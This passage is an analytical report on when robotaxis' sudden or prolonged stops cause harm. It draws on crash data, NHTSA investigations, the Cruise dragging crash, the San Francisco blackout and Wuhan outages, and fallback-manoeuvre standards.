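A robotaxi has no driver to cancel a mistaken stop, so other vehicles might run into it more often. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined this in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, using the crash reports that US law requires from robotaxi companies. Because these include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

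Crash rates could be calculated only for Waymo, because the other companies published little or no mileage. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver, none of them on motorways. The table compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities and years, also excluding motorways. The last two rows cover only crashes between two vehicles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
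|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

Waymo's cars were hit from behind in 13 of their 64 crashes, or 20%, compared with 11% for human drivers. The higher share alone doesn't show that Waymo's cars provoke such collisions, because it also depends on how often they have other crashes. Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was lower than that of human drivers (0.26 against 0.43), but its overall crash rate was lower by a larger proportion (1.28 against 4.06).

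The comparison tests fairly directly whether Waymo's braking surprises people, because the driver behind is nearly always human, whether a person or a computer is driving in front. In Teoh and colleagues' other results, Waymo's skill is harder to separate from the failings of drunk or distracted human drivers.

Thirteen crashes are too few to establish a difference of 40%. The confidence interval just includes equal rates, and nine more crashes would have made the rates equal. The result also depends on which bumps the researchers considered worth reporting. Across all companies and types of operation, they judged 209 of 262 front-to-rear crashes too minor. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo, but a slightly lower threshold could still have removed the difference. The data are therefore better evidence that people did not hit Waymo's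 cars unusually often than that they hit them 40% less often.

Differences in roads could also affect the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much this affects the rates. The mix of cities has little effect on the overall result, since weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives 67% fewer crashes for Waymo instead of 68%.

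The reports do not show whether the danger comes mainly from braking or from standing still. Across all companies, the robotaxi was stationary in 429 of the 736 crashes. Of these, 14% were serious enough to report, compared with 43% of those in which it was moving at 11 to 24 mph. But these figures include every type of crash, and a robotaxi counts as stationary whether it was waiting at a red light or had stopped for a shadow. To estimate the risk per minute of standing in a lane, researchers would need to know how long each vehicle had been stopped and why.

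Waymo's own comparison, published in a peer-reviewed journal, covers 56 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers. Waymo's researchers handled unreported crashes differently, by adding an estimate of them to the human figures or by looking only at severe crashes. The agreement between the two methods makes the overall safety benefit more credible. Neither percentage measures how often Waymo's cars are hit from behind, so a large reduction at intersections could coexist with a bad record of stopping in traffic.

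Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a smaller share of front-to-rear crashes than Waymo: 7 of its 41 crashes were front-to-rear, compared with 19 of Waymo's 64. This is weak evidence about Cruise's braking, because there isn't enough mileage data to calculate crash rates. Cruise also had a larger share of side-on collisions, which lowers the share of every other type.

### Investigations into needless braking

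Defect investigations start from complaints, so they can include needless braking that did not cause a crash. NHTSA opened the longest such investigation, into Tesla, on 16 February 2022, after drivers reported that their cars slowed suddenly on clear roads with cruise control or a more advanced driving system switched on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the opening document, lists 354 complaints among an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data, the number of complaints had reached 758.

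NHTSA closed its investigation into unexpected braking on 29 June 2026, by which time it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents, most of them from Tesla's own records. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026) gives the number of complaints when the investigation opened as 314, not 354. Typically, a car at motorway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions.

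The size of the slowdown helps to explain why. If the driver behind copies it after a reaction time $\tau$, the gap between the cars shrinks by

$$\Delta g=\tau\,\Delta v$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed lost. For a slowdown of 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, this is about 13 metres. A follower 45 metres behind at 108 km/h has plenty of room left, though one only 10 metres behind does not. If the car had stopped completely, the same delay would have used up all 45 metres.

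If the 25,900 reports were a random sample of such slowdowns and included every resulting crash, the absence of crashes would put the risk below about 1 in 8,600 per slowdown, with 95% confidence. That is far lower than the 2% chance of a rear-end collision in the earlier example of a hard stop. The sample is not random, because drivers choose whether to complain. But drivers whose cars had been hit would have had more reason to complain than those who were only startled, which makes the absence of crashes more reassuring.

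The case is weaker evidence about emergency stops. NHTSA treated the slowdowns as separate from Tesla's automatic emergency braking, which sounds a warning and works even when cruise control is off. The cars also kept moving, partly because a driver could override the slowdowns. In a robotaxi, the same mistaken detection might stop the car completely.

Tesla released two software updates, in February and March 2022, to change how the cars slowed. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but fading publicity may explain some of the fall, because complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. Tesla's data also showed some behaviour consistent with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests that removing a sensor can increase false detections,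 although the closing document doesn't give rates for the two designs.

NHTSA required no further action from Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a safety defect.

A separate NHTSA investigation of hard braking by Cruise's robotaxis did end in a recall, in August 2024. The recall is another reason not to treat Cruise's small share of front-to-rear crashes as a sign that its cars braked well.

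### Injuries without a collision

A hard stop can also hurt the people inside the vehicle. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes a 2026 TechCrunch review of injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. TechCrunch found at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 among people testing vehicles for Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, including sprains and whiplash from sudden braking and swerving.

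Eleven of the injuries happened in 2025 among employees of Transdev, a contractor that supplies test drivers to Waymo. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

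Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes two causes of sudden stops by a Zoox car. It often braked for debris that was not there, and Zoox contractors also said that its software sometimes shut down, causing the car to stop suddenly. Better object detection would not prevent the stops caused by shutdowns.

The records are too incomplete to calculate an injury rate. The regulator requires employers to report only some injuries to workers, so the records leave out passengers. There are no figures for miles driven or hard stops. Some of the injuries came from swerving. Test cars also run unfinished software, which may brake needlessly more often than the version used to carry the public.

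These injuries belong in $D$, the harm that a hard stop causes without a collision. In the earlier example, $D$ was 0.1 and a collision from behind had a harm of 20. If one hard stop in a thousand injured an occupant as badly as such a collision, $D$ would rise by 0.02, and the braking threshold would rise only from 0.5% to 0.52%. The injuries are a stronger argument for reducing false alarms than for raising the threshold, because a test driver may experience many hard stops in a year of work.

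### When the driver behind is at fault

Police and insurers usually blame the driver behind for a front-to-rear crash, and that driver is usually at fault under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety too. But a needless stop can cause a crash even when the driver behind is at fault. If a hard stop makes a collision from behind 100 times as likely as in the same few seconds of normal driving, about 99 of every 100 collisions during such stops would not have happened without the stop, even if every driver behind was following too closely.

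Teoh and colleagues recorded both which vehicle hit the other and which contributed most to the crash. In the 53 front-to-rear crashes serious enough to report, across all companies, the robotaxi was the striking vehicle in about 6% but the likely main contributor in 13%. So in at least four of them, they considered the robotaxi the likely main contributor even though it had not hit the vehicle ahead. They worked from short descriptions written by the companies, often with parts removed, so they may have missed other such cases.

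Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reached a similar view after reviewing individual crashes. In one case, a Waymo car hit a child near a school and might have been driving too fast for the conditions. In the other cases where Waymo may have made a mistake, the car had stopped in the wrong place or for too long. One of these was on a motorway, which the IIHS comparison excludes. Waymo's rate of collisions from behind could therefore change as it drives more on motorways, by an amount that cannot be estimated from the city figures.

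Crash records also make it hard to tell what a stop prevented. If a robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian and another car hits it from behind, Teoh and colleagues count only a front-to-rear crash, because the pedestrian was not hit. Their method avoids counting pedestrians who were never in a collision, but it classifies the crash the same way whether the stop may have saved someone's life or was for a plastic bag.

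### Harm that leaves no crash report

When a driver swerves into the next lane to avoid a suddenly stopped car, the incident usually doesn't appear in the records. Such near misses are probably much more common than crashes, so counting them would reveal a problem earlier. Cars can already record hard braking and the distance to the vehicle behind, so manufacturers could report how often that vehicle came within, say, one second of a collision.

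When a stop causes a crash further back in the line of traffic, the car that braked first may drive away, and the police report may list only the damaged vehicles. NHTSA's original order to robotaxi companies covered crashes that an automated vehicle contributed to without being hit, but a company can report such a crash only if it finds out about it. The driving software might not recognise a crash behind the car.

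Since June 2025, NHTSA's order has required companies to report fewer minor crashes, with damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. Teoh and colleagues welcome the change because it makes comparisons with human drivers easier. It will also remove many low-speed rear-end crashes from the public data, where they are one of the few signs that a vehicle's stops surprise other drivers.

Crash rates don't count delays. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine for ten minutes without touching it, the robotaxi's miles are included in its crash rate but the incident is not. A fleet-wide stop in which no vehicle is hit is also left out. If someone dies because an ambulance arrives late, a hospital may record the death without linking it to the car that blocked the road.

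## Incidents in which the stopped vehicle was the hazard

Reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances, fire crews or ordinary traffic come mainly from city officials, journalists, passengers and the companies themselves. Many involve a single car stopped in the wrong place. But in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, large numbers of cars stopped on the same day, in each case because of a shared cause.

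### Single vehicles near emergency scenes

In a case reported in March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. It obstructed an ambulance heading to the scene until first responders moved the car, according to Tandon and colleagues, who rely on a local news report. In Hollywood in September 2025, a food delivery robot paused while crossing a road and blocked a fire engine.

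*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the procedure San Francisco's fire crews follow when a robotaxi is in their way. A firefighter walks up to the car and tries to direct it with hand signals, which would usually be enough to get a human driver to move. If that fails, the firefighter talks to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that the firefighter can drive it away.

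The procedure also depends on somebody at the company answering. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid an area. Dispatchers then called Waymo's hotline for first responders five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The problem continued until the mayor sent a text message.

The harm a stopped car does depends heavily on who needs to get past it. A four-minute stop does almost no harm on an empty street but could be fatal if it blocks an ambulance. Autonomous cars are also more likely to stop at emergency scenes, which are full of things that driving software handles badly, such as closed lanes and police officers who overrule the traffic lights. The average risk per minute stopped, across all stops, would understate the risk of stops at emergency scenes.

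### What a list of incidents can support

Tandon and colleagues' table is a useful collection of such cases, but its eleven rows are not eleven separate events, so the count is not very informative. Five rows come from a single California Assembly committee hearing in April 2024, and some of these are general complaints with no place or date, for example that driverless cars "stop suddenly". Another row summarises repeated stops in travel lanes that San Francisco's transport agency reported in 2023.

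Some of the sources also had a stake in the matter. One row of the table describes about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. The table labels the source a court case, but it is a filing in which the city asked the state regulator to reconsider its approval of Cruise's expansion. The city had good reason to collect Cruise's worst failures, but that doesn't make its account false, and it was better placed than most to know which streets were blocked.

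Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their list is small and incomplete, and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. They looked for stops that a car might have avoided if it had understood people better. That method would not make the list a representative sample of the problems robotaxis have in dealing with people, though they hope it is one.

A single well-documented case can prove that stopping can cause a particular kind of harm, such as blocking an ambulance, and therefore that a stationary car is not always safe. If investigators have the car's recordings, the case can also show how the harm happened, but not how often such harm occurs. San Francisco complained about the lack of data on this when it asked the regulator to reconsider Waymo's permit, which did not require the company to report what the city called "street interference incidents".

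A case alone also can't show that stopping was the wrong decision, since that depends on what would have happened otherwise. The alternative is fairly clear when a car is standing in front of an ambulance, because a competent driver would have pulled aside. But a car that stopped because it had detected something it couldn't identify might otherwise have hit a person.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

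One of the best-known cases in the table is often told wrongly. Tandon and colleagues write that a robotaxi judged its surroundings unsafe and stopped suddenly on top of a pedestrian, which caused more harm. But their table says the pedestrian was dragged, which a stationary car cannot do, and Gioino (2026), in *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*, gives the distance as 20 feet (about 6 metres).

A human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her and reaching about 7 mph (11 km/h) before its final stop. This order of events comes from the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order of October 2023 and the recall report Cruise sent to NHTSA the following month.

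According to Cruise's recall report, the robotaxi moved again because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to get out of traffic. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise commissioned to investigate, described the same sequence in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The two impacts had already injured the woman, but the harm the robotaxi could most easily have avoided came when it left the lane and dragged her. This would not have happened if it had stayed where it first stopped.

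The mistaken version may have arisen partly from how the facts came out. The Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended with the first stop. Cruise disputed this. Anyone who saw only that part would not know that the car had moved again, and would naturally ask whether it had been right to stop.

The crash is therefore evidence about moving off, the third of the three periods of risk. It also counts against a rule that a stopped car should always clear the lane. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car left in the lane may be hit again. But it is very dangerous if someone is under the car, and the Cruise software didn't establish whether anyone was. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay put after a crash like this one, but cars that do this will block the road more often.

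### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and it waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

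The table combines times from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission with those in SFMTA's reply.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark. According to Waymo, its cars have no notable problems with them for several hours. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power. |
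| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and cars wait longer for answers. |
| 17:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then delays. |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day. |

Most of this fits Waymo's explanation that a backlog of requests left cars stopped at intersections. Fortune reports that one resident saw five cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment. But the car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before the backlog began, so the backlog can't have caused every stop.

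Soon after the event, the law professor Smith offered three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, labelling them as speculation. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless links, the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo later reported that over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That would be surprising if the cars, which were waiting for an answer, had lost contact altogether, but it doesn't show how well Waymo managed the queue.

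### How many cars stopped

In the area affected by the blackout, 829 Waymo cars operated between noon and 11 pm and had 1,593 stoppages, an average of about 1.9 per car. Reports often give a figure of more than 1,500, but differ on whether it is the number of stoppages or of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, incorrectly wrote in its summary of a March 2026 hearing that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled.

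Waymo at first claimed that its count of 1,593 stoppages was confidential, then chose to release it. The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes after which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that nobody can be certain a car needed help unless an expert reviews each case. It adds that some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour.

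Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every stoppage had happened at one of these signals, the rate would have been roughly one stoppage for every four or five crossings. The true rate must be lower, but nobody outside Waymo can calculate it. The 7,000 crossings are also weak evidence that the cars kept roads clear, because a car that waits for 20 minutes and then crosses safely still counts as a success.

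Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours, an average of about five cars standing at any moment between noon and 11 pm. If the average stoppage lasted 15 minutes, the figure would be 36 cars.

According to SFCTA, staff had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, which matches the remaining 4% of stoppages. Waymo points out that its count of retrievals includes cars parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knows of two occasions when first responders had to move a car, while SFMTA found at least four in the city's records.

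Those records contain only 42 separate robotaxi incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. If each were a different stoppage, the city would have recorded fewer than 3% of the stoppages. Most stoppages probably inconvenienced few people, which explains some of the gap. But SFMTA also believes its count is far too low, because its staff were busy keeping the transport system running. Neither number measures the harm, because Waymo's includes many harmless stops and the city's leaves out harmful ones that nobody had time to report.

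### How a queue can stop a fleet

A calculation shows why a system that had worked for years could fail within minutes. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 40 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant 1.5 minutes. On a normal day, a car drives for 120 minutes between requests. The fleet makes about eight requests a minute, which keep 12 of the 40 assistants busy. A car almost never has to wait for an assistant, and only about 1% of the fleet is stopped for help at any moment.

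If the traffic lights fail, each car might need help after every 10 minutes of driving. At 1.5 minutes per request, the 40 assistants can answer at most about 27 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets help once every 37.5 minutes. It spends 10 of those minutes driving, 26 waiting and 1.5 being helped. At any moment, about 73% of the fleet is stopped.

In general, with $N$ cars, $c$ assistants, $s$ minutes per request and $D$ minutes of driving between requests, the average wait is roughly

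$$W\approx\max\left(0,\ \frac{Ns}{c}-D-s\right)$$

The formula ignores the short waits that occur when several requests happen to arrive together.

| Driving time between requests | Average wait | Share of the fleet standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | Almost none | 1% |
| 40 minutes | A few seconds | 4% |
| 20 minutes | 16 minutes | 47% |
| 10 minutes | 26 minutes | 73% |
| 5 minutes | 31 minutes | 87% |

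The limit is 36 minutes of driving between requests. Requests could become three times as frequent as normal and passengers would hardly notice, so experience with small outages is a poor guide to large ones. Below that limit, stopped cars accumulate quickly. If the driving time between requests suddenly drops to 10 minutes, about 46% of the fleet is stopped after 10 minutes and 63% after 20. Once requests return to normal, the assistants need about half an hour to clear the backlog.

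A company therefore has very little time to react. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to rise sharply. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended it as soon as the cars began having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. But suspending the service doesn't clear the streets immediately, because cars returning to the depot still have to cross intersections with dark signals. This may be why the city received the most reports after the suspension.

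Hiring more assistants is expensive. In the example with 10 minutes of driving between requests, doubling their number to 80 would cut the wait to about 7 minutes, but 47% of the fleet would still be stopped. Eliminating the wait would take about 130 assistants, or the original 40 if the cars drove for 36 minutes between requests. Waymo chose to reduce requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars request fewer confirmations there, and an alert warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The drawback is that a car will sometimes cross without confirmation where a person might have told it to wait.

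The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. With 40 assistants, one becomes free every 2.25 seconds on average, even when the queue is 26 minutes long, so a car blocking an ambulance could get help within seconds if the company put it first. The company first has to know which car it is, and during the blackout the people who knew were on hold on the hotline. Waymo told the hearing in March that it had since introduced a form of triage.

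The example uses invented numbers, because Waymo would not tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car. It also leaves out cars that block each other. In pictures of the blackout, Smith noticed robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. If the car at the front is still waiting, the one behind it can't move even after an assistant answers it, so the assistants would have to free the cars from front to back.

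### What the standing cars blocked

SFMTA describes three cases in which Waymo cars affected the fire department during the blackout, beginning with the one at the substation. In the second, an ambulance on its way to a call near Natoma Street came upon a disabled car. At 5:28 pm staff first asked Waymo to move it, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. In the third, a car fully blocked Grant Avenue while an additional fire crew was trying to reach a burning building. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

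These times come from dispatch records made during the events, so they are more reliable than later recollections. The records do not include what happened to the person waiting for the ambulance. SFMTA warns that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the blackout, which slowed all traffic. The robotaxis' effect is easier to identify when one is stopped directly in front of an ambulance.

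Between 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers also handled 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The fire department received 58% more calls than usual, partly because people were stuck in lifts.

The blackout increased both the number of stopped cars and the need for clear roads. A company that estimates the harm of a blocked lane using only ordinary days will miss this, because the worst blockages are likely to happen during blackouts, earthquakes and large fires.

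The stopped cars also held up public transport. In seven of the 42 incidents in the city's records, a Waymo car was in the way of a city transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. If 30 people were on board, they would have lost more than 20 hours in total because of one car.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads immediately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes him as saying the company complied. The call worked this time, but a city with several robotaxi companies and no working phone network could hardly depend on such calls.

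### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

The Wuhan outage was more dangerous for passengers because some cars stopped in fast traffic. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, operated hundreds of cars in the city. Police began receiving reports of stopped cars at about 8:57 pm, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). Videos showed cars stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them.

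The number of cars is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* attributes a figure of more than 100 to the police. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. Later articles give figures from 80 to about 200. About 100 seems the best estimate, but there is no published count to check it against.

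Police reported no injuries, but TechNode reports several collisions in which other vehicles hit the stopped cars from behind. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* also mentions videos of rear-ended cars. Nobody has published the number of crashes or the vehicles' speeds. A few collisions without reported injuries on one evening are too few to show that stopping in a fast lane is safe.

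The danger from a stopped vehicle grows quickly with the speed of approaching traffic. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 37 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 75 metres from 80 km/h. Suppose the vehicle in front hides a stationary robotaxi and its hazard lights, then swerves when the driver behind is only 40 metres from the robotaxi. At 50 km/h that driver stops just in time, but at 80 km/h the driver hits the robotaxi at 73 km/h unless there is room to swerve too.

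The passengers had to choose between staying in a car that might be hit and walking across a road like a motorway. They could open the doors from inside, but those stopped in the middle lane, with traffic on both sides, were afraid to get out. Some waited for nearly two hours. Their risk while stopped included the risk of leaving the car, which a calculation based only on collisions with the vehicle would omit.

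Some passengers got help more easily than others. One pressed the SOS button after waiting ten minutes and reached a person within seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That person told him there was a network fault, and he got out. For another passenger, the system hung up each time he pressed the button, and he had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, as 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports. As in San Francisco, there were too few people to deal with many cars stopping at once.

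A third passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that his car had stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road and left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. If his account is right, at least one of the cars could still drive and did not have to stay in a live lane.

### What caused the Wuhan outage

Police gave the preliminary cause as "system failure", a term broad enough to cover almost any fault. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the results of a full investigation. No official final findings are known to have been published. FintecDaily reported on 5 September, about a month after the service partly resumed, that Baidu still had not disclosed the cause.

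Two explanations have circulated in the press. The first is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's computers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped at once. By July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presented a lost connection as the established cause, without naming an official source. Passengers had also heard about a "network issue" from an automated message and from customer service staff, who may not have known what had happened.

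The second explanation is that Baidu's own engineers stopped the cars. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reported in April that a preliminary investigation found that engineers had ordered moving cars to stop where they were in order to collect data. Carscoops attributes the same claim to an unnamed source. This explanation is more specific than the first, and the reports link it to the investigation, but it is still second-hand. The final report was expected by the end of May.

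The two accounts point to different design faults. If the cars stopped because they had lost their connection, Baidu had chosen a default that let one failure stop a hundred cars, and each car needed a way to reach a safe place by itself. If engineers ordered the stop, the cars may have worked as designed, and better sensors or a more reliable network would not have prevented the outage. Baidu would instead need to limit how many cars a single command can stop at once and have each car leave the traffic lane before stopping.

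## Where a vehicle may stop: fallback design and the rules

A car that leaves the traffic lane before stopping needs more of its equipment to work than one that stops in its lane. It has to find a gap, steer into it and keep driving for longer after something has gone wrong. Designers therefore rank stopping places by how safe they are and how hard they are to reach, and regulators decide which ones are good enough.

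### From a straight stop to carrying on

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop straight ahead | Brakes | The car drifts out of its lane on a bend |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, steering and lane detection | Another vehicle hits the stationary car |
| Stop on the shoulder | The same, plus sensors to the side and rear | A collision during the lane change |
| Stop in a refuge | The same, plus power for the journey and a way to find the refuge | Another fault on the way |
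| Continue at reduced capability | Enough to drive slowly or on easier roads | A fault that the car has not detected |

*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024), the standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. It sets detailed requirements only for the two simplest types. In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes without following the lane. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay in the lane.

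A car that stops in a straight line can leave its lane on even a slight bend. If it travels a distance $d$ in a straight line on a bend of radius $R$, it drifts sideways by about $d^2/2R$. A car braking from 120 km/h at 4 m/s² travels 139 metres before it stops, so on a bend with a radius of 2,000 metres it ends up 4.8 metres to one side, in the next lane or off the road. Braking at 8 m/s² reduces the drift to 1.2 metres but makes a collision from behind more likely.

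ISO describes the aim as stopping in the "safest achievable way", which is not necessarily the fastest. The car may break traffic rules, for example by stopping in a lane. Its collision avoidance system works separately and in parallel, so a car that is stopping gently can still brake hard for a pedestrian. The standard applies only to light vehicles. It does not cover how a car detects a failure or decides to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

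*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, ranks a car's fallback options. If backup equipment allows, the car finishes its trip, perhaps at a lower speed or only on certain roads. Otherwise it parks outside the traffic lanes, and if it can't do that, it stops in its path. The consortium wants the car to remain able to make a controlled stop throughout the fallback, and to stay stationary afterwards even without power. Fail-safe trajectory planning likewise lets the car attempt something better than stopping only while it can still make a controlled stop.

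*Fail-safe*, a documentation page for the open-source driving software Autoware, describes three responses the software can make when it detects an abnormality. It can begin a comfortable stop, pull over to the side of the road, or make an emergency stop, braking as hard as possible. By default, it can switch from either of the first two responses to an emergency stop, but not back. By contrast, Beyerer and colleagues' planner could ease from full to gentle braking when that lowered the risk.

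Autoware's standard launch configuration does not use the pull-over, so the car stops without moving to the side of the road. Once the car has stopped, the software reports that the stopping manoeuvre has succeeded and that the vehicle is in a safe condition. A company can enable the pull-over and add its own checks on the stopping place.

Other programs can also send Autoware a request to stop the car. Each request stays active, and blocks the autonomous and remote driving modes, until someone cancels it under the sender's name. If a monitoring program requested a stop and then crashed, a remote operator might be unable to move the car out of a traffic lane until someone cancelled the request.

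### When the lane is safer than the shoulder

Suppose a car with damaged sensors is in the lane next to the shoulder and expects to wait 30 minutes for help. On this road, other vehicles hit a car standing in the lane once every 1,000 minutes on average. The probability of being hit during the wait is

$$1-e^{-30/1000}\approx 3\%$$

Moving to the shoulder instead carries a 0.5% risk of a collision on the way because the sensors are damaged. If vehicles hit a car on the shoulder once every 20,000 minutes, waiting there adds 0.15%. The total is about 0.7%, so the shoulder is much safer.

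The order reverses if help comes quickly. Moving over has a fixed risk $p$, while the benefit of being on the shoulder grows with time. The two options are equal after

$$T^*=\frac{p}{r_{\text{lane}}-r_{\text{shoulder}}}=\frac{0.005}{0.001-0.00005}\approx 5.3\ \text{minutes}$$

where $r_{\text{lane}}$ and $r_{\text{shoulder}}$ are the strike rates per minute. Several other changes can also alter the answer.

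| Change to the example | Risk of staying in the lane | Risk of moving to the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Help arrives after 3 minutes | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Both strike rates are ten times lower | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| The car has to cross another lane first, at the same risk | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| The damage raises the risk of moving over to 5% | 3.0% | 5.2% |

The case with lower strike rates is less clear because the risk of moving over may also be lower. That risk will be below 0.5% if strike rates are low because there is little traffic, but it may not be if they are low because traffic is slow.

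The collisions also differ in severity. A lorry hitting a stationary car at 90 km/h will usually do more harm than a car scraping another that is moving at a similar speed. If the collision with the stationary car is five times as harmful, the shoulder becomes the better choice after about one minute.

The car can rarely predict how long it will have to wait, and the average wait matters more than the most likely one. Suppose a remote assistant solves nine out of ten problems in two minutes, but the tenth needs a recovery truck that takes an hour. The average wait is then 7.8 minutes, which is longer than the 5.3 minutes at which staying and moving over are equally safe. The car should therefore move over, even though staying would be safer nine times out of ten.

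These numbers are only illustrative. A real estimate would need the rate at which stopped vehicles are hit on each kind of road and at each time of day, and robotaxi crash records do not include how long each car had been stopped.

### Whether a stop in a live lane should count

If a car can't reach the shoulder safely, stopping in the lane may be the right thing to do, but the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that this doesn't make the result acceptable. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he proposed replacing the single term "minimal risk condition" with two.

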